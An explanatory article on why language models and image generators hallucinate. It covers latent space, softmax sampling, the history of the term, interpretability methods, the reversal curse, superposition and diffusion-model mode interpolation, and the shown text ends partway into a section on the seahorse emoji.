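# Why language models hallucinate: latent statistical structure and the meanings people expect

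## What are a latent space and a hallucination?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Its output is nearly always fluent and often correct. Researchers and journalists call fluent output a hallucination when it is false, unsupported by the document it is supposed to rest on, or meaningless, and nothing in the text shows that something is wrong.

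A language model turns input text into output text by computing with long lists of numbers, called vectors. The space of these internal vectors is the model's latent space. It forms during training rather than being designed by programmers, and things that occur in similar circumstances in the training data tend to end up near one another. One explanation of hallucination is that nearness in latent space follows the statistics of the data, while readers expect other relations, such as sameness, opposition and truth. On this explanation, fabrication and nonsense appear where the statistics don't match what readers expect. To judge it, readers need to know what the vectors are and how the model produces a word from them.

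### From a prompt to a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a fixed order of steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The prompt "The capital of France is" probably becomes five tokens, one for each word. The network then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. At this point, the vector for "is" doesn't depend on the other words in the prompt.

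The embeddings are the starting values of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can pick up information from "capital" and "France". The rest of the layer processes each position separately. After dozens of layers, the vector at the last position summarizes the whole prompt in a form useful for ranking possible next tokens, and has little to do with the word "is" itself.

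The ranking uses a final matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the internal vector by that token's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. This score is called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

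Real models use vectors with thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the internal vector at the end of the prompt is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Token vector | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 20.09 | 62% |
| Lyon | (1, 0.5) | 2×1 + 1×0.5 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 38% |
| banana | (−1, 0) | 2×(−1) + 1×0 = −2 | 0.14 | 0.4% |

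The wrong answer Lyon comes out more than one time in three, while banana comes out about once in 240. The difference comes from the token vectors. The first coordinate strongly separates the French cities from the fruit. Only the second separates Paris from Lyon, and the gap between their logits is half the internal vector's second coordinate. Moving the internal vector from (2, 1) to (2, −1) puts Lyon ahead of Paris by 61% to 37%, with banana still below 2%. For banana to lead with the second coordinate still at 1, the first would have to fall from 2 to below −0.5. So in this arrangement a modest disturbance gives the wrong city, and it takes a larger one to give something absurd. The numbers are invented to illustrate this, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models behave the same way.

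The last step is sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Users can set a temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of Paris rises to 73% and that of banana falls almost to zero; at 2, the probability of banana rises above 4%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) describes the effect of temperature on small networks that wrote text character by character. (They were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, but the scoring and sampling work alike.) High temperatures produced more variety and more mistakes. Near zero, a network trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham repeated one clause about startups endlessly. A low temperature doesn't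 prevent errors. If the internal vector is (2, −1), lowering the temperature only makes the wrong answer, Lyon, more likely.

### Why words with similar contexts end up close together

Training sets all of these vectors. The network receives a stretch of real text and computes probabilities for the next token, and a training program then adjusts every weight slightly to raise the score of the token that actually came next. Karpathy illustrates this with the word "hello" and a vocabulary of four letters. After "h", his untrained network gives the correct letter "e" a score of 2.2 and the wrong letter "o" a score of 4.1, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 13% and 84%. One update might raise the score for "e" to 2.3 and slightly lower the others. Training repeats this many times over the whole body of text.

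An update changes each token's vector in the unembedding according to the internal vector, h, and the probability the model gave that token, p. If the token came next, the update adds a small multiple of (1 − p)h to its vector. If it did not, the update subtracts a small multiple of p·h. Each token's vector therefore becomes roughly a running total of the contexts in which the token appeared, minus the contexts in which the model gave it probability but it did not appear. Paris and Lyon both appear in contexts such as "The train to … leaves at nine", "She was born in …" and "a hotel in central …", so the updates pull their vectors the same way and the two end up close together. Text about peeling and ripeness pulls banana's vector in a different direction.

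Linguists had the underlying idea long before neural networks made use of it. In the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward distributional semantics, the view that the contexts in which a word occurs capture its meaning. Training a model to predict text puts this view into practice and has the same limits. Most contexts that suit Paris also suit Lyon, and only a few, such as the sentence about the capital, distinguish them. For France, those few are so common in the data that a large model will have no difficulty telling the cities apart, but for the second city of a small province there may be only a handful. The update rule also favours the token that appeared in the text, whether or not the text was right.

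Image recognition provides a clearer example of the same thing. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes generating images with networks that had been trained to sort photographs into categories. The process started from random noise and altered the image little by little until the network classified it as, for example, a banana. The images generated for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. *Inceptionism* suggests that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A person who knows what a dumbbell is leaves the arm out, but the network had learned only from photographs in which the two appeared together.

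### Latent codes that a program draws, and internal states that a prompt fixes

"Latent space" means something slightly different for image generators, and the difference affects what one can claim about hallucination. In a variational autoencoder, a classic design, an encoder network compresses each training image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. To make a new picture, a program draws a code at random, usually from a bell curve in each coordinate, and runs the decoder on it. The decoder produces a picture even if the code falls in a region where the encoder placed no training images.

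In a language model, the prompt and the weights fix the internal vector, so there is no such draw. Chance enters only at the end, when the program picks a token, though that token then becomes part of the next prompt and so affects later vectors. "The model sampled a bad point in latent space" therefore describes fairly literally what can go wrong in an image generator, but it is at best a loose metaphor for a chatbot. A strange prompt might still produce an internal vector unlike any in training, but that is a separate claim about the prompt and the network, and it needs its own evidence.

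### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers at least three different faults. The most familiar is factual error, a statement that is false about the world. When asked about the Canadian province of New Brunswick, for example, ChatGPT said the comedian Samantha Bee was from there, but she is from Toronto. It replaced one Canadian place with another, the same sort of mistake as writing Lyon instead of Paris.

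Unfaithfulness is a conflict with a given source. In 2023 ChatGPT produced a summary of a gun-rights foundation's legal complaint against the attorney general of Washington State. The summary did not resemble the complaint, and falsely said that it accused a radio presenter of embezzlement in a post he had never held. Researchers on summarisation distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source does not contain. An extrinsic addition can be true, so a summary can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

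Language models can also produce nonsense, which follows most of the rules of the language but has no coherent meaning. Karpathy's Paul Graham network, which had about 3.5 million parameters and was trained on only a megabyte of essays, wrote that "a company is a meeting to think to investors". We can't call this false, because it is hard to say what would make it true.

Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for publications between 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 that defined the term, with no consistent definition among them. That count somewhat overstates the variety, since some of the papers took their definition from another paper. But even within machine translation, three groups of researchers described hallucinations differently, as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate"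 and "abnormal and unrelated". These differences matter because an inadequate translation, unlike an unrelated one, may still be about the right subject, so an explanation that fits one need not fit the other.

### How the word changed sides

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, "hallucinate" meant to be in error, to be deceived or to lie, according to Grammarphobia (2023), a blog on English usage. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) traces the word's use in computing to two separate origins in early technical reports. In text processing, it described a fault from the beginning. In a 1982 report on automatic summarising, John Tait complained that a program named FRUMP matched incoming text to its built-in expectations regardless of what the text said. He called this "the hallucination of matches", and much of his complaint was that the program gave no indication of difficulty.

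In image processing, "hallucination" referred to a method. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up noisy fingerprints. He planned first to obtain a network that turned random input into plausible fingerprint patterns, a stage he called hallucination, and then to modify it so that, given a real print, it would produce a similar but clean one.

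Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, did something similar for surveillance pictures, in which faces are often tiny. For each spot in the small image, their algorithm found the training face that looked most similar there and copied its fine detail. It then solved for the large image that best fitted both the copied detail and the original pixels. From several 12 by 16 pixel versions of a face, it could make a 96 by 128 pixel image, with eyebrows and lips for which the input held hardly any evidence. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and presented this as a strength. Once the algorithm had around 5,000 training samples, it beat ordinary interpolation on faces almost every time. The same procedure did worse than interpolation on fifty miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. It filled gaps with what was typical of faces, which helped only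 when the picture was of a face.

The two lines came close to each other in 2015. Mordvintsev and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary photographs. They picked a layer of the network, altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, and repeated the process. A cloud that slightly resembled a bird became more birdlike with each pass, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. They wrote of "dreams" and of over-interpreting an image, and the technique became famous as DeepDream. A month earlier, Karpathy had reported that a network trained on Wikipedia produced a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and remarked, with more amusement than worry, that the model "just hallucinated it". Machine translation researchers were soon using the word for fluent output unrelated to the input, and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 it spread to medicine and the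 newspapers. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeats a claim that the chatbot sense began with a *New York Times* article of February 2023, but Karpathy had used the word this way about eight years earlier.

Many people want to drop the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues relay two objections from psychiatry, that a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, and that the metaphor associates a product's defects with schizophrenia. In the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, Tshilidzi Marwala adds that the word excuses developers because it makes a predictable design failure look like a charming quirk. Pearson objects more fundamentally that it makes falsehood sound like an exception, as if the model usually reported facts about the world. He thinks all of the output is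 an attempt to sound right and would rather call it bullshit, as would Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

The worked example partly supports Pearson, because the same multiplication and softmax produce both Paris and Lyon, with no separate routine for errors. But the internal vector could still carry some sign of uncertainty in coordinates that hardly affect the final ranking, and a change of terminology can't settle whether it does.

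No alternative term has so far replaced "hallucination". The most popular is "confabulation", which in medicine means filling a gap in memory with invention, without intending to deceive. Ted Selker, in Communications of the ACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, describes confabulations as plausible stories that connect known things. A letter quoted by AuntMinnie gives the invented reference as the typical case, because it makes sense as a statement but has no real source. The term suits factual errors well, but it fits Karpathy's sentence about companies rather badly. Maleki and colleagues note that confabulation, like hallucination, has links to mental illness, and they lean towards "fact fabrication".

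### Tools for looking inside

Anyone who has a model's weights can print every internal vector it computes. Each vector is a list of several thousand numbers that means nothing to a reader, so researchers have developed a handful of methods for interpreting these vectors.

Most of these methods look for features, which are directions in latent space that correspond to recognisable concepts or properties. In the example above, the first axis is a feature for French cities, so the further an internal vector points along it, the higher Paris and Lyon score. Real models seem to have many more features than coordinates, so the features overlap and a single coordinate seldom means anything on its own.

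A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo this overlap. Researchers train it to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They then name each feature by looking at the passages in which it is strongest, but these names can be wrong.

The logit lens applies the unembedding at an earlier layer, such as one halfway up the network, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting token ranking might show Paris in the lead before Lyon overtakes it in a later layer. This ranking is reliable only to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

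A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the vectors contain information that predicts the property, but the model may not use that information.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy the vector at one layer and position from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that vector contained enough information to determine the answer. If the answer stays the same, the deciding information was probably somewhere else or spread across several places.

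## Does the geometry a model learns match the relations people expect?

Readers rely on unstated relations between words. For example, they know that happy means much the same as joyful and the opposite of sad, and that a robin is a bird, and a more typical one than a penguin. They also know that if Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of a piece, then the composer of that piece is Uriah Hawthorne. The space a model learns has only positions, distances and directions, and researchers have to test by experiment which of the relations above it captures.

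### Similarity and opposition

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. To compute it, one combines two vectors as for a logit and divides the result by both their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Words with opposite meanings usually score high, as synonyms do, rather than near −1 as people might expect, because they occur in the same contexts. Both "happy" and "sad" appear with "person", "feeling" and "day", so training moves their vectors the same way, as it does with Paris and Lyon.

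Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector measures how much the word is used like a mood word, and the second measures how pleasant the mood is. If happy is (5, 1) and sad is (5, −1), their cosine similarity is 24/26, or 0.92. Now add a third coordinate for literary style, which is 0 for happy and sad, and let joyful be (5, 1, 3). The similarity of happy and joyful is only 0.86, so happy is closer to its opposite than to its synonym.

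The vectors still contain the opposition, but it is obscured by the component the words share. Subtracting (5, 0), the average of the two mood words, leaves (0, 1) for happy and (0, −1) for sad, which have a cosine of −1. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) derives a general version of this result, in which an antonym's vector is proportional to the negative of the original word's vector within a small set of words of one category. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) had earlier trained word embeddings with added information about synonyms and antonyms, which made the two easier to distinguish.

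Trained language models also seem to contain information about how words are related. For *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from the lexical database WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained probes to classify the relation. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe correctly classified 98% of the opposites but only 74% of the synonyms, where guessing would give about 20%. Opposition, which cosine similarity handles badly, was the easiest relation for a probe to detect. Some of the opposites probably differ only by a prefix such as "un-", which would make them easier to classify. Diera and Scherp also changed the probe's classifications by altering features inside the models, but they did not measure whether this changed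 the text the models produce.

Nearness is even less related to truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" differ by one word, and the two city names occur in many of the same contexts. If Sydney became the capital, the false sentence would become true and the true one false, but the distance between them would hardly change. Distance alone does not separate true statements from false ones, though some direction in the space might.

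### Relations as directions

A relation can also appear as a constant step between word vectors. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". How well this works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one.

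The linear representation hypothesis generalises the idea to say that networks represent features as directions in latent space. Much of the work with probes and sparse autoencoders depends on it. The strong form says that every feature is a direction, but there are counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle, which makes sense because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that a result for one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or models.

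Researchers can also miss a direction by looking for the wrong concept. One group trained probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes told black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers trained probes to distinguish "my discs" from "your discs" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The network clearly represented the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the colors a spectator would use.

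Another finding in the survey bears more directly on factual errors. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. Someone who understands what a chief executive is can apply the idea to any company, however obscure, whereas the geometry of these models is regular mainly for relations with many examples in the training text. Even without a linear representation of the relation, a model might still recall a particular chief executive in some other way.

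### Categories and their typical members

Distance is a poor way to express category membership because it is the same in both directions. Every beagle is a dog, but most dogs are not beagles. A probe can recover some of this asymmetry. On Llama 3.1, Diera and Scherp's probe recognised general-to-specific pairs, such as dog and beagle, 84% of the time, and specific-to-general pairs 75% of the time.

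A less demanding test is whether members of a category end up near one another. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used three psychology datasets from the 1970s that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had judged how well each item fit its category; an orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. The researchers took vectors for these items from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They then scored the overlap between the clusters and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

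The average was about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, reached 0.60, at least matching models a hundred times its size. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives much lower scores for the input embeddings on each dataset. None is above 0.29, and most of those for the Llama and Qwen models are under 0.1. The agreement for input embeddings may therefore be much weaker than the average of 0.45 suggests.

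The models matched people's judgments less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by their cosine similarity to their category, such as robin to bird, and compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. In the input embeddings, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.38 for BERT-large and below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next word. For Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, they were between 0.35 and 0.44. The correlations were generally even lower in the layers that separated the categories best. As with opposites, a probe might find information that cosine similarity misses, so the result shows only that distance in these models does not follow typicality.

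The paper's most ambitious claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of meaning. To measure this, it defines a cost:

L = I + βD

Here I is the number of bits an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between items and the centres of their clusters. The number β sets how much D counts, and the researchers set it to 1. If eight items are all in one cluster, I is zero, but D is as large as it can get. If each item has its own cluster, I is three bits and D is zero. With two clusters of four, I is one bit and D is whatever spread remains within the clusters. L is low when the clusters are compact and need few bits.

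Clusters from every model had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep less tidy categories that are useful for flexible reasoning. But k-means is designed to minimise D, the squared distances to the cluster centres, so almost any grouping made for another purpose would have a higher L. Across thirteen models, L also had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The typicality result is better evidence of a mismatch because its method doesn't favour either outcome in advance.

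A robin is a typical bird partly because of how it looks, moves and sounds, and a model trained on text learns about these only from what people write. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. People had rated, for example, how exciting a word is, and how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which newer models have since replaced.

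The models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5 on most non-sensorimotor questions (those not about the senses or movement), but the correlations were clearly weaker on questions about the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less well than another person's ratings did. Across four models, the model did no worse than a person in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor questions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual questions, though they also differ from text-only models in other ways.

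The models wrote these ratings as answers, so the ratings don't measure distances in latent space. They do suggest that models differ most from people where people rely on bodily experience.

### Why "A is B" does not give "B is A"

Identity is symmetric, and a person who learns that A is B can normally answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small new dataset of facts about them. One group of 30 facts always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of …") and another always put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order.

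When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. In the reverse order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid discussing private individuals. Llama-1 models without such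 training showed the same pattern.

However, when "A is B" is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". The failure is in what training stores in the weights and doesn't show that the models can't follow the logic.

The reversal curse may come from the way training updates a model. Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" raises the score of "Abyssal" after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", but it doesn't raise the score of "Uriah" after a mention of *Abyssal Melodies*, because the title comes after the name in the sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also attributes the curse to this one-way training signal.

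Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this explanation for a single-layer transformer in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model's weights are like a table of links from each name to each possible answer. Training on husbands ("Alice's husband is Bob") strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, but leaves the links from Bob to all the wives equally strong. If someone then asks for Bob's wife, every wife in the data gets the same score. The proof makes strong simplifications, such as fixing the attention weights and treating "husband" and "wife" as exactly opposite vectors.

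Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the reversal curse arises because a transformer represents the same person inconsistently in different roles and mixes up the representations of different people. They connect this to the binding problem, the question of how a mind ties separate pieces of information to one object. Their model design, which learns by predicting internal representations, overcame the reversal curse without specially reversed data.

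Other remedies change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma and colleagues instead added sentences that seem to add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to about 50% on a hundred invented couples. When the added sentences were worded like "The name of Alice is Alice" instead, the model never learned the reversals, and in about 60% of tests it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Even with the better wording, accuracy ranged from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. The better wording may have worked largely because it also gave the model practice in answering "Alice" to a question about a wife.

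The results in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) fit that suspicion. The researchers used masking, which hides some words in a training sentence and has the model restore them, so the model sometimes has to work out the first name from the second. On the invented celebrities, masking raised reversal accuracy to 86.4% for BERT-large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B, compared with almost zero under ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy fell to 0%.

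They then found that the internal vectors for each fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish the change from a fact to its reverse from the change to an unrelated fact. In BERT-large, it confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. The models seem to have learned two separate facts where a person would see one, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. So even where a remedy produces the right answers, the geometry doesn't reflect the symmetry of identity.

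### More features than dimensions

A model also has to fit everything it learns into a limited number of coordinates. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that language models can refer to many more place names than the residual stream has dimensions. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a space with 4,096 coordinates could hold only 4,096 features. A model can store more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model must read each feature with a linear operation.

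Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, in which one feature partly activates others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was rare enough, the networks arranged them as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose the features are chess, Peru, jazz, tax and snow, in that order around the pentagon. To read a feature, the network scores the internal vector against the feature's direction, the same way it computes a logit.

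| Feature | Angle | Reading for a text about chess | Reading for a text about chess and jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Peru | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Jazz | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Tax | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Snow | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When a text is about chess alone, Peru and snow also get weak readings. The network can remove these weak readings by subtracting 0.35 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only chess. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes learned corrections of this kind and notes that they work only while the total interference stays small. When a text is about both chess and jazz, the same correction removes the readings for both and leaves Peru at 0.27, so the later layers process the text as if it were about Peru.

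Such accidents should be less common than the example suggests. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that serious damage comes from features that are active at the same time. If chess and jazz each turn up independently in one text out of a thousand, they coincide in one out of a million. Large models also have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude, although many small overlaps can add up.

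The overlap is not always random or harmful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features with related meanings are likely to share part of their direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), small networks trained on features that often occur together arranged them to reinforce each other, which produced clusters of related meanings like those in real language models. A feature that usually reinforces a related one usefully might also strengthen it when it doesn't apply, but this is a guess, and the clusters are not evidence that such errors occur.

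No one appears to have shown that superposition causes hallucinations. The closest evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail. An attacker can choose changes whose interference adds up, but ordinary questions aren't chosen that way. To establish the link, researchers would have to reduce the interference between features in a language model without otherwise changing its knowledge, and see whether it fabricates less.

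The rest of the evidence also doesn't show that the mismatch causes hallucination. Researchers have found that distance doesn't reliably follow opposition or typicality, and that learning a fact in one direction doesn't teach a model the reverse. But a model that lacks the right answer could still say that it doesn't know. None of these studies changed a language model's geometry and then checked whether its false statements changed.

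## What does a generator produce where its training data gives no guidance?

No training set covers everything. A generator can end up between the examples it learned from, combine familiar ideas in a way that has no valid output, or receive meaningless input. It still produces output in each case, because a decoder turns any code into an image and softmax always gives probabilities that add up to 100%. Researchers like these cases because they can often say exactly what the right output would have been, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

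### Gaps between training examples

A variational autoencoder is trained to rebuild images accurately, which favours well-separated codes for different kinds of image. A penalty also pulls the codes towards the bell curve from which the program will later draw, and this favours spreading them evenly. The compromise between these aims usually leaves some regions with few training codes.

Suppose a code has a single coordinate, and the encoder puts nearly all images of the digit 3 around −1.5 and nearly all images of the digit 7 around 1.5, with almost nothing between −0.5 and 0.5. About 38% of draws from a standard bell curve fall in that gap. This example exaggerates the problem, since the penalty would push the codes closer together. The decoder almost never had to rebuild an image from the gap during training. Because it is a continuous function, its output changes gradually from a 3 to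 a 7 as the code crosses the gap, and halfway it may produce a shape that is neither digit.

This gradual change is often useful. A code between those of two faces usually decodes to a third plausible face, and a decoder that couldn't interpolate like this would only reproduce its training images. But the decoder interpolates between digits in the same way, even though a digit's identity, unlike the width of a face, doesn't vary continuously.

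Diffusion models, which many image generators use, have a related problem. During training, a program adds random noise to images and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The network's noise estimate is equivalent to an estimate of the score, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. The score gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and how steeply.

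The score is easy to calculate if each "image" is a single number, x. Let half of the training data come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is then 0.04, and the true score is

score(x) = (tanh(x/0.04) − x)/0.04

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, almost entirely between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. The score therefore pushes points right of the midpoint towards 1 and points left of it towards −1. The score is zero at the midpoint, but its slope there is (1/0.04 − 1)/0.04 = 600, so even a point slightly off centre gets a strong push.

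A network learns gradual functions more easily than abrupt ones. Suppose it learns (tanh(x/0.4) − x)/0.04 instead, which has a slope of only 37.5 at the midpoint.

| x | True score | Gentler score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The two scores are nearly equal at x = 1, where there is plenty of training data, and differ most in the gap. Because the score is the slope of the log density, adding it up from the midpoint to a peak shows how much more probable the peak is. The peak is about 134,000 times as probable as the midpoint under the true score, but only about 280 times as probable under the gentler one. A program that follows the gentler score for long enough will therefore leave many more samples in the middle, where there is almost no training data.

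In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found this effect in trained networks. In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples, some of which fell between neighbouring peaks, or modes, where the training set had no data. More training data, more denoising steps and wider spacing between the peaks each reduced the number of these samples. With 25 peaks in a two-dimensional grid, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

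Aithal and colleagues then replaced the network's score with the true one, and the stray samples disappeared. This shows that the errors came from what the network had learned, not from the sampling procedure. But the true score would correct any fault in the learned one, so this test alone doesn't show that smoothness was the problem. To check that, they plotted the two scores side by side. The learned score changed gradually between the peaks, where the true score jumped sharply.

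Nobody knows the true score for real photographs. As a step towards them, the researchers drew small black-and-white images with three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. About 5% of the images the trained model generated contained two shapes of the same kind, although no training image did.

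Here the researchers looked for interpolation in the network's internal vectors, because a picture with two squares isn't an average of two pictures with one square each. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the vectors for images with two squares lay between those for images with one square near the top and those for images with one near the bottom. Because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the true score.

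Image generators are known for drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still produced sharp images of hands with missing or extra fingers, some with as many as eight. So the popular explanation, that hands in photographs are small and often hold something that hides the fingers, can't be complete. But the claim that interpolation causes these errors rests on a comparison with the two squares. The network might instead draw each finger correctly from its immediate surroundings without taking into account how many the hand already has.

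The researchers could also detect many of the bad samples. At each denoising step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished image. This estimate settled in the last steps for valid samples but kept changing for samples in a gap. In the one-dimensional test, a filter based on this variation removed 95% of the stray samples and kept 98% of the valid ones. On about 130 labelled images of hands, it removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the others. Aithal and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate, though the filter relies only on the estimate being unstable for bad samples.

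Stray samples can also build up. When the researchers repeatedly trained a new model on the previous model's output, the samples between the 25 peaks multiplied. By the twentieth generation, the peaks had almost merged into one. Filtering the output before each round of training slowed the process.

### A combination with no matching output

There has never been a seahorse emoji, but GPT-5 and Claude both said in 2025 that there was one. When users asked to see it, the models produced a fish, a horse or a shell, sometimes followed by a long run of corrections and more wrong emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* mentions that people on Reddit and TikTok were also arguing about whether it existed.

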